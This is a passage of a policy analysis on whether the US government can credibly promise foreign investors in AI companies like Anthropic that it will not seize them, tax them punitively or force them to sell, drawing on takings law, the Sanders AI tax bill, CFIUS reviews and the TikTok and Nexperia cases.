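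On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's ruling prevents a general boycott by military contractors, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of work done for it.

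Lin accepted evidence that, if the measures returned, Anthropic would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Its shareholders had no prospect of compensation, since Anthropic had asked the courts to stop the measures, not to award damages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and said that customers might delay buying its products or demand extra protection in their contracts.

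### The June export controls

The government disrupted Anthropic's business without buying anything from it. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, who had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competitors' models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal for any model that can write secure code.

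The Commerce Department usually imposes export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and it exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. It does not require the government to compensate companies for lost sales. Fable was back among Anthropic's products by its October prospectus, so the interruption was short. But the episode showed that the government could halt sales of a leading model almost overnight, without a trial or a vote in Congress.

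### When the government has to pay for regulation

Two wartime cases about mines show roughly when the US government must compensate a company for intervening in its business. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines that it considered nonessential to close, so that miners and equipment could go elsewhere. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court upheld compensation for one company's losses. By analogy, the government might owe nothing for switching off Anthropic's models, but would have to pay if it started running them itself.

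A regulation can still count as a taking if it goes too far. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic harm to the owner, how much the measure upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and the kind of action the government took. Owners rarely win. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that reduced a property's value by 75 percent or more, and it has said that owners of goods for sale should expect even less protection than owners of land.

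AI shareholders would have particular trouble showing that they had not expected regulation, because a government lawyer could cite the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. Investors in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost on similar grounds. The government took control of both companies in 2008 and from 2012 took nearly all their profits, while private shareholders kept their shares. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the shareholders' takings claims, partly because the law already allowed the companies' regulator to take control. If Congress passed a law allowing a regulator to take over AI companies in an emergency, the government could make much the same argument against anyone who bought shares afterwards.

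The company would have a stronger claim if the government made it hand over its model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that disclosing them can be a taking, though not if the law already allowed the disclosure when the company submitted them. Any compensation would normally go to the company, and shareholders usually cannot sue separately over a measure that harms them only by harming the business.

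### Shares in exchange for favours

The US government has also acquired shares by agreement. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, two weeks after Trump demanded that its chief executive resign. Intel issued about 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was nearly $25. The government used $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Existing shareholders kept their shares, but their portion of the company shrank by about a tenth.

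Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) say in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that by June 2026 the administration had acquired stakes in more than 20 companies without clear government-wide authority from Congress. They doubt that such deals are really voluntary, since the government also decides on a company's federal contracts, antitrust cases and data centre permits. Shareholders seeking compensation would have to show that the company had no real choice.

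An AI company's owners might get no compensation even if they proved that a takeover was illegal. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG and required nearly 80 percent of the company in return. A trial court found in 2015 that the Fed had no legal power to demand the shares, but it awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the shareholders' claim because only AIG had the right to bring it.

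Trump suggested extending this approach to AI on 5 June 2026. He said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and described this as making the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a tax payable in AI companies' stock. OpenAI then discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, BNN Bloomberg reported in July (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). The Irish Times described the talks as early (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wanted the other leading companies to give 5 percent as well (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). Neither Trump's suggestion nor OpenAI's offer appears to have led to a deal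 by early December 2026.

Giving the government 5 percent of an AI company would cost foreign investors much less than a seizure. If Anthropic issued that much new stock to the government for nothing, GIC's $15 billion holding would lose about $750 million. The stake would give the government a small incentive to protect the share price, but it would bear only five cents of every dollar that its own regulations cost shareholders, which is unlikely to restrain it much. The government might also ask for more stock later.

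### What the promise would have to name

A bare promise not to nationalise would leave most of these methods open. It would need different wording for each.

| Method | Who could act | What owners would receive | What the promise should say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking all the shares | Congress, or the president under a statute | Market price | No compulsory purchase, even at full price |
| Taking only the controlling shares | The same | Unclear, perhaps nothing for ordinary shareholders | No taking of votes or of power to appoint directors, however few shares are involved |
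| Running the company for a time | The president under a statute | Payment for its use and some losses | No government managers, even temporarily |
| Compulsory orders | The president, under the Defense Production Act | The company's usual price | Orders only for existing products, on the usual terms |
| Blacklists and export bans | The president and the departments of War and Commerce | Usually nothing | Published reasons, a time limit and quick review by a court |
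| Negotiated stakes | The administration and the company's board | Whatever the two agree | Market price, and a vote of the other shareholders |

The founders control the general vote at Anthropic, so the shareholder vote would protect foreign investors there only if the owners of the ordinary shares voted separately. The promise would also have to cover sales forced by CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, if the government then bought the shares itself.

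Blacklists and export bans are the hardest measures for a commitment to cover, because Bostrom's model depends on the host government keeping its power to stop dangerous work. Promising never to restrict an AI model would therefore be reckless. The government could instead agree to compensate shareholders if it singled out one company for longer than, say, 180 days and could not show a court evidence of a specific danger. It would also have to limit any exception for emergencies, because a promise that lapsed in any war would not have prevented Wilson's wartime seizure of the railways or Truman's of the steel mills.

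## Can a government promise not to tax AI companies punitively?

Tax is the hardest of the three powers for a government to limit in advance, because a government needs taxes but can manage without ever nationalising an AI company or ordering a foreign fund to sell its stake. If AI replaces many workers, the government may need to collect far more from AI companies as its revenue from taxing wages falls, so promising never to raise their taxes would be reckless. The government can only rule out certain kinds of tax, and there is no clear line between a high tax and a seizure.

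### Where a tax becomes a seizure

A tax on profits already works much like part-ownership. If an American AI company makes a taxable profit of $100 million, the federal government collects 21 percent and the shareholders keep $79 million. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) says the economist Dean Baker describes this as a partnership, because the government also bears part of any loss by letting the company deduct it from later profits. If the government also took half the company's shares, the other shareholders' portion would fall to $39.5 million. Raising the tax rate to 60.5 percent instead would leave shareholders with the same amount. The main differences are that shares carry votes, and that a later Congress could cut a tax rate more easily than it could hand back the shares.

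A tax that falls only on particular companies or owners may be punitive, but governments often single out an industry for ordinary reasons, as they do with fuel duties and bank levies. A tax that only foreign shareholders pay is more suspicious, because they cannot vote against it and American shareholders have little reason to oppose it.

The rate matters too, but there is no particular percentage at which a levy stops being a tax. Germany's Constitutional Court suggested in 1995 that the state could not take more than about half the yield on property, but later backed away from the idea (Hemel 2024, *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*). The US tax on excess profits reached 95 percent during the Second World War.

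A retroactive tax is closer to a seizure than one that Congress announces in advance, because investors can no longer avoid it by investing elsewhere. A tax payable in shares is even closer, because it transfers control of the company as well as wealth.

A usable promise could combine these tests. The US government might promise never to tax AI profits at more than, say, 15 percentage points above the rate for other large companies. It could add that any new tax would apply only to future profits, be payable in cash, and fall no more heavily on foreign shareholders than on Americans. Congress could still raise corporate tax on all companies if it had to support millions of unemployed people.

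### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published on 18 June 2026, would break most of that promise. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level the largest models reached in 2023. Computing infrastructure includes chips for AI data centres, so the tax would cover Nvidia as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with other businesses, such as Alphabet, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and only the AI business would owe the tax.

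The separation rule might also force some shareholders to sell. It says an AI company could not be "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI. If "held" covers minority stakes, Amazon and Google would have to sell their shares in Anthropic, and Singapore's GIC, whose business is investment, might have to as well. The bill does not define "held", and its drafters may have meant only parent companies.

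Each company would pay by issuing new shares until the Treasury Department held 50 percent of the total. It would have to issue as many new shares as it already had, which would halve every existing holder's percentage. GIC's stake in Anthropic would fall from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent, or from $15 billion to $7.5 billion at the listing price. This loss would be ten times the loss from OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent. If a company underpaid, the government's portion would rise to 60 percent.

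Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also require the company to give the government one share for every share it later issued to investors or employees. The table shows the effect on an investor with 10 million shares in a company worth $1 trillion, which later raises $200 billion by selling new shares. It assumes that the tax does not change the company's total value.

| Stage | Total shares | Government's shares | Share price | Investor's stake |
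|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1 billion | None | $1,000 | 1%, worth $10 billion |
| After the first tax | 2 billion | 1 billion | $500 | 0.5%, worth $5 billion |
| After raising $200 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | $400 | 0.33%, worth $4 billion |

To raise the $200 billion, the company sells 500 million shares at $400 each and gives the government another 500 million for free. Without the bill, it could have sold 200 million shares at $1,000, and the investor's stake would still be worth $10 billion. In effect, the existing private shareholders give the government 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. Anthropic raised about $200 billion in 2026.

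The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share. At Anthropic, this would apparently mean one new Class F share and one new Class T share, matching the ones held by the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The government would then have half of the general vote and half of the trust's power to choose directors. It could block almost any decision but could not impose one.

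A seven-member commission would cast the government's votes and appoint as many directors as the government's shares allowed. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. Directors appointed by the commission could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the other shareholders' financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The idea for the tax came from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They did not envisage the government taking a controlling stake, but warned that even a low rate could eventually give it one if it collected the tax every year.

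The bill might create pressure for that. It would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care, but AI companies rarely pay dividends. Avi-Yonah points out that the government would have to sell its shares to raise money, make the companies pay dividends or collect more shares, and that collecting shares repeatedly could completely dilute the private owners. If the government took another 5 percent of a company every year, the other shareholders would have about 60 percent of their original stake after ten years.

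Congress has not passed the bill, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law. But the idea appeals to more than Sanders's usual supporters. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposes it but conceded that it resonates even with conservatives, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In 1999, Trump proposed a one-time tax of 14.25 percent on the wealth of the richest Americans to pay off the national debt. For an investor who expects to hold AI shares for 20 years, the idea's popularity is a greater risk than this bill.

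### Whether the Sanders tax would be constitutional

The bill describes its tax as an excise, which is a tax on an activity or transaction. This matters because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct tax", but not an excise, among the states by population. That is nearly impossible when the thing taxed is unevenly spread. Hemel and the law professor Rebecca Kysar estimated that a tax on household wealth above $5 million, divided this way, would need a rate 20 times higher in West Virginia than in Connecticut. A tax on AI companies would be even harder to divide, because a state without any would still owe its share. The Sanders tax would therefore fail if the courts classed it as direct.

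Supporters can cite *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), in which the Supreme Court accepted a tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But taking half of a company's shares looks more like a property tax, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that people would probably see their proposal as one in economic terms. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the majority left open whether Congress would have to divide a wealth tax among the states, but four of the nine justices appeared to think it would. Glogower (2024) argues that this view is a misreading of the Constitution and shields the rich from taxation, but courts could still adopt it.

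The other objection is that the tax is a taking, for which the government must pay compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin argued this before the bill's text came out, in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He wrote that if Congress could avoid compensation by calling a seizure a tax, it could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones rather than confiscating them. That reply is weak, because an investor loses as much when every share falls to half its value as when half the shares are taken.

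*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* makes a better argument from the long history of taxes paid in goods. It cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells because they were ordinary articles of commerce. Listed shares are also easy to buy and sell, but unlike oyster shells they carry votes, and Sanders has said he wants the government to use those votes to block harmful decisions.

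According to Glogower, a payment looks more like a taking than a tax if it falls on a particular person, is tied to a particular property or serves a particular purpose. The Sanders tax would cover a whole class of companies, which makes it look more like a tax. But it would be tied to specific shares, and the proceeds would go into a special fund. The current Supreme Court would probably reject it on one ground or the other. If the justices called it a taking, the government would owe about $750 billion for half of Anthropic at the listing valuation, which would defeat the purpose of the tax.

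### Few limits on a tax paid in cash

Most of these objections would not apply if Congress taxed profits and collected the money in cash, because the Sixteenth Amendment lets it tax income without dividing the tax among the states. A 70 percent tax on AI profits would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than the Sanders bill, even though it could cost shareholders more.

Congress did something similar to the oil industry in 1980. As the government lifted price controls, Congress imposed a tax of up to 70 percent on the difference between the price of a barrel and a base price close to the old controlled one. It exempted some oil from the far north, because the average Alaskan well cost about 11 times as much as one in Louisiana. Producers sued, arguing that the exemption broke the constitutional rule that excises must be "uniform throughout the United States". A lower court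 struck down the whole tax, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), holding that Congress has wide latitude to decide what to tax. After that case, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Uniformity Clause*, any tax defined in nongeographic terms meets the rule. A tax on AI models above a certain size would meet it even if every company that trained one was in San Francisco.

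Congress can also raise taxes retroactively. In October 1986 it created a deduction for estates that sold shares to a company's employee stock plan, and accidentally let estates claim it on shares they had bought just to resell to the plan. An executor named Jerry Carlton bought 1.5 million shares in the telephone company MCI for $11.2 million and sold them to its employee plan two days later for $10.6 million, which cut the estate's tax bill by $2.5 million. A year later, Congress closed the loophole and backdated the change to October 1986, so the estate lost the tax saving on top of the $631,000 it had already lost on the trade.

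The Supreme Court allowed a retroactive tax change in *United States v. Carlton* (1994) because Congress had a legitimate purpose and had pursued it by rational means. "Tax legislation is not a promise," the majority wrote, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought that reaching back more than a year before the legislative session would raise "serious constitutional questions", according to the law review article *Retroactive Tax Legislation*. In the 1920s, the Court refused to let Congress apply the first gift tax retroactively, so a new AI tax might be more vulnerable to challenge than a change to an existing tax. But in *Moore*, a federal appeals court accepted a tax on foreign earnings going back 30 years, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision. AI investors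 therefore have reason to assume that Congress can tax last year's profits.

A tax bill is also unusually easy to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, but Hemel explains that tax legislation can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. A promise in the tax code would therefore also be easy to repeal.

Even a tax that Congress meant to collect only once would make the next one easier. In 1798 Congress imposed a one-time property tax to prepare for a possible war with France, and in 1802 it abolished the offices that collected internal taxes. It brought property taxes back in 1813 and 1815, then used the 1815 law as a model during the Civil War. The Sanders bill would similarly leave behind a commission and a reporting system that a later Congress could reuse.

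### Section 899

The Sanders bill would treat foreign and American shareholders alike. In May 2025, however, the House of Representatives passed a proposed tax on foreign investors, known as Section 899, as part of Trump's budget bill. It was aimed at investors from countries whose own taxes Washington called unfair. Britain and France each had two such taxes: a digital services tax, which falls mainly on American technology companies, and a tax that let them collect more from a multinational if it paid too little elsewhere.

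The United States normally takes 30 percent of the dividends that American companies pay to foreign investors, and tax treaties often reduce this to 15 percent. Section 899 would have added 5 percentage points a year for investors from the targeted countries, up to 50 percent. A French fund that bought Alphabet shares expecting to pay 15 percent could have been paying 35 percent four years later. The House version would also have cancelled a tax exemption for the targeted countries' governments, including their sovereign wealth funds. GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX would probably not have been affected at first, because Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had adopted neither kind of tax.

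Banks and business groups warned that Section 899 would drive foreign money out of the United States. The Senate drafted a milder version, but Congress dropped the section only after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 26 June that the other G7 countries had agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the international minimum tax. Bessent asked Congress to remove Section 899, and Trump signed the budget bill without it on 4 July. The Republican chairmen of the two tax committees said they would act immediately if the other countries broke the agreement.

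The foreign investors escaped the tax because governments made a deal, and they had no legal right to keep the old tax rates. Section 899 was not a tax on AI companies, so a promise worded like Bostrom's, which protects companies from special punitive taxes, would not have stopped it. The promise would also have to cover taxes on the companies' shareholders. Investment treaties might not protect those shareholders either, since many exclude most tax measures.

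### Fixing the public's share in advance

Keeping taxes low may not reassure investors for long. Hemel argues that low taxes on capital can make a later seizure more likely, because they let inequality grow until voters demand drastic redistribution. A government could instead decide now how much of any AI windfall the public will get, so that it would have less to gain from seizing the rest.

The economists Eduardo Engel and Ronald Fischer worked out what such an agreement might look like in *Optimal Resource Extraction Contracts under Threat of Expropriation* (2010). In their model, a foreign company pays to develop a mine or oil field before anyone knows how much it will earn. The more profitable the project becomes, the more likely the government is to expropriate it, and expropriation wastes some of the project's value. The company invests only if it expects to recover its costs on average.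 Under the best contract, it keeps all the revenue up to a fixed cap, and the public gets the rest. The government can set the cap by auction, awarding the project to the company that bids the lowest cap.

Suppose a project costs $10 billion and is equally likely to earn $4 billion, $12 billion or $50 billion. A flat tax of about 55 percent would let the company break even on average and leave it with $22.7 billion in the best case. The company would also break even on average if it could instead keep all earnings up to a cap of $14 billion. The government would then have $8.7 billion less to seize in the best case, when it is most tempted to do so.

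A cap is harder to set for an AI company, which has no single construction cost because it keeps spending on new models. The company would also have little reason to improve its products once it reached the cap. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit, but it dropped such limits when it restructured in 2025. The public would therefore need a firmer claim to the excess than a company's own rules provide.

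Mining countries have more often fixed the tax rate. Under a tax stability agreement, the government promises in a contract not to raise a project's taxes for a set number of years. From 1974, Chile let foreign investors lock in their total tax rate for at least ten years. The fixed rate was 49.5 percent until a 1993 reform cut it to 42 percent. Some investors chose the 42 percent rate even when the ordinary rate was 35 percent. Peru charges companies with mining stability agreements an extra 2 percentage points of income tax. Investors who pay more for a stable rate evidently value the promise.

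These agreements have not stopped governments from asking mining companies for more money when metal prices rise, but they have given the companies something to bargain with. After an earthquake in 2010, Chile offered mining companies six more years of stability if they temporarily paid higher royalties. In 2011 Peru negotiated a special levy with companies whose agreements protected them from its new mining taxes.

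Disputes can still arise over what an agreement covers. Peru charged royalties on ore from a newer processing plant at the Cerro Verde mine of the American company Freeport-McMoRan. It said that the mine's 1998 agreement protected only an older part of the business, and an arbitration tribunal sided with Peru in 2024. An AI company would face the same question with each new model or line of business, so its agreement should cover the whole company.

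AI companies can also make promises of their own. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that they commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its example, a company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's total output, 1 percent of those between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company that made $5 trillion in profit when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion. The promise costs little today because few investors expect profits on that scale.

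The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit humanity as a whole, so it would do little to reduce the US government's temptation to seize a company. The company in the example would still have more than $4.5 trillion in profit, and Americans would receive only part of the $488 billion. Congress could put a similar rising scale in the tax code. It might charge the ordinary rate on most AI profits and 60 percent on those above 1 percent of world output, and promise not to add any other tax that applied only to AI companies or their foreign owners. Investors could then work out the most tax they would have to pay before deciding whether to buy shares, and the government would collect much of any windfall without breaking its promise.

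## When can a government force foreign owners to sell?

The US government already gives some foreign investors a limited promise not to make them sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, checks foreign investments for national security risks. Once CFIUS clears an investment, the government largely gives up its power to undo it under the law that governs these reviews. This is the closest US law comes to Bostrom's promise of no forced divestment, but it would not cover many holders of AI shares.

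### Which investments CFIUS covers

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The U.S. Code defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether exercised or not exercised", and sets no minimum percentage. In one example from the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), a foreign company gains control of an American company by buying 9 percent of its voting shares and negotiating a contract that gives the buyer power over important decisions. Some commenters complained that such a low threshold would discourage foreign investment, but the department kept it.

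Since 2018, CFIUS has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A leading AI company would probably qualify, because it holds personal data on millions of Americans and its models could count as critical technology if they came under export controls. CFIUS can review these smaller investments only if they give the foreign investor access to technical information that is not public, a seat or observer on the board, or a say in how the company uses its technology or data. It can therefore review a 4 percent stake that comes with the right to observe board meetings, but not a 7 percent stake bought on the stock market with none of these rights.

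Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can be exempt from review of these smaller investments if they meet certain conditions, according to CFIUS, but they still face review if they take control of a company. The exemption does not cover investors from Singapore, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, whose state funds own shares in Anthropic.

### From filing to presidential order

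Suppose an Abu Dhabi fund agrees to buy 15 percent of an American AI company and take a board seat. Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but it is compulsory for some deals involving critical technologies and for some state-backed investors who buy 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive business. Most investors with substantial money at risk file anyway, for the protection that clearance gives them.

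CFIUS then has 45 days to review the deal while the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat. If the committee is still worried, it has another 45 days to investigate, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. It can negotiate or impose conditions at any point. For example, it might clear the Abu Dhabi deal if the fund gave up its board seat. If no condition would remove the risk, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

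The president can block a deal only after finding credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security, and concluding that most other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. If the investor has already bought the shares, the attorney general can ask a court to make it sell them. The law doesn't guarantee the investor a fair price or any compensation.

Few cases reach the president. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, counts 168 investigations between 2008 and 2012, of which only one led to a presidential decision. Investors withdrew during 38 of the others. Companies often withdraw when they learn that CFIUS will recommend against them, because a presidential order would publicly label them a security threat. CFIUS therefore stops far more investments than the number of orders suggests.

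### What a court can review

The only presidential order in those years was against Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens. In 2012 it bought four companies in Oregon that were developing wind farms near a US Navy installation, and told CFIUS only after completing the purchase. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, and a district court threw out most of Ralls's case.

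In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (July 2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the ban on judicial review did not cover a constitutional complaint about procedure. Ralls already owned the companies, so the government could not take them away without due process. It had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president decided. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the opinion, dissented in the Anthropic case twelve years later.

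This lets an investor respond but gives it little chance of keeping its shares. The government can withhold the classified evidence, which may be the part that matters, and the president can read the investor's reply and issue the same order again. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) adds that most investors notify CFIUS before they close a deal, when their property rights are still conditional, so the ruling may not help them. A fund that already holds AI shares is in a better position on that point.

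Ralls settled with the government in 2015, and its other claims remain untested, according to Abdelhady in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*. One was that the president had exceeded his legal powers, which the district court had dismissed without deciding whether it was right. Scholars cited in Takiguchi (2026) argue that judges are generally much more lenient with a president than with an agency.

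### The safe harbour

When CFIUS tells an investor that it has finished with a deal, or the president announces a decision not to block it, the investor gets a legal safe harbour. CFIUS can then reopen the deal only if somebody involved gave the committee false or misleading information or left out something important, or if somebody seriously broke a condition of the clearance and no other remedy would be adequate.

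Suppose CFIUS clears a fund's 5 percent stake in an AI company worth $100 billion. Ten years later the company is worth $2 trillion, the armed forces depend on it, and a new president dislikes the fund's home government. None of these changes would let CFIUS reopen the deal. This is very strong protection for an investor, because it holds when a government would most want to break its promise.

But clearance covers only the deal that CFIUS reviewed. If the fund later bought another 5 percent and gained a board seat, the committee could review the new purchase. However, an investor that CFIUS has cleared to take control of a company can later buy more of it without a new review. In another of the Treasury Department's examples, CFIUS clears a foreign company's purchase of 40 percent of an American business, with important rights over it, and the foreign company buys the remaining 60 percent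 three years later.

Investors who never file have no safe harbour. Individual departments normally have three years to call for a review of a completed deal, but the committee's chair can do so at any time. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 for about $1 billion, without filing, and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS began investigating two years later, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. Because CFIUS keeps filings confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell which foreign stakes in AI companies it has cleared.

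Most foreigners who buy listed AI shares have nothing to file. A purchase that leaves an investor with 10 percent or less of the votes does not count as taking control if the investor is purely passive. CFIUS therefore cannot order a Norwegian pension saver to sell 50 Anthropic shares, and it could not order GIC to sell shares it had simply bought on the Nasdaq. Investors lose this exemption if they develop another purpose or act inconsistently with passive investment, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the current rule. For example, a state fund might lose the exemption if it began pressing an AI company to open a data centre in its country.

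Bostrom's suggested limit of 20 percent for each country is twice the limit for passive investors. A fund with 15 percent would not automatically have control, but it would have to persuade CFIUS that it did not.

The safe harbour's widest gap is that it limits only one law. The CFIUS statute leaves every other federal power intact, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency. If a president froze shares held by a fund, the fund would still own them but could not sell them, vote them or collect dividends. Congress can also pass a new law that forces a particular owner to sell, as it did with TikTok.

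### Marconi and General Aniline

The US government was pushing foreign owners out of important companies long before CFIUS existed. In 1919 American Marconi, which Britain's Marconi company controlled, was the largest radio company in the United States. The US Navy had taken over its stations during the First World War. Naval officers feared that Britain, which already dominated undersea telegraph cables, would dominate long-distance radio as well.

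No law could force a sale, so two officers asked General Electric not to sell its best long-distance transmitter to the British company, and to help set up an American radio company. Without the transmitter, and with its main stations still under Navy control, American Marconi had poor prospects. The British company agreed to sell its shares to General Electric, and the other shareholders exchanged theirs for shares in a new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voting stock and required its directors to be American citizens. In 1927, Congress applied a 20 percent limit to every company with a radio licence.

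General Aniline and Film, an American maker of dyes, chemicals and photographic film, fared worse. A Swiss holding company, later called Interhandel, owned most of its shares. The US government believed the real owner was IG Farben, the German chemical giant, and in February 1942 it seized about 97 percent of the stock under the Trading with the Enemy Act, paying nothing at the time. Interhandel sued in 1948, saying it had cut its ties with IG Farben before the United States entered the war.

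The government ran the company for more than two decades while the case went on. In 1962, Congress allowed the sale of the shares before the courts had settled who owned them, and the government and Interhandel then reached a compromise. American buyers paid about $329 million for the shares at an auction in 1965, and Interhandel received about $122 million of that (37 percent) after waiting 23 years.

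### TikTok

By 2024, about 170 million Americans used TikTok, and ByteDance still owned it because the 2020 order had stalled. Congress feared that China could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. In April 2024 it passed a law that gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app. The law applied to apps in which owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea held 20 percent or more, and it let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

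ByteDance argued that the law violated free speech and took its property without compensation. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in December 2024, the second partly because ByteDance could still sell the business for whatever buyers would pay. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered only the free speech argument and unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

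Trump then put off enforcing the law five times, though Congress had allowed only one extension. A sale closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of a new joint venture, just under the legal limit. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX took 15 percent each, and other investors, many of them existing ByteDance shareholders, took the rest. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, while analysts' estimates were often $30 billion or more. The comparison is rough, because ByteDance kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company.

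This case is relevant to state investors in AI because the United States forced a company from one foreign country to sell, and the buyer was an arm of another foreign government. American officials were evidently not worried about foreign ownership as such. A promise to "foreign investors" in general would therefore cover many owners who are at little risk, and the owners who most need it would find it hardest to get.

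### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in stages from 2018 for about $3.6 billion. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take a veto over Nexperia's main decisions for up to a year. He said he feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's other executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and handed control of almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to an administrator.

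China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of chips. The minister suspended his order in November 2025, after China began allowing exports again, but the court kept its measures in place.

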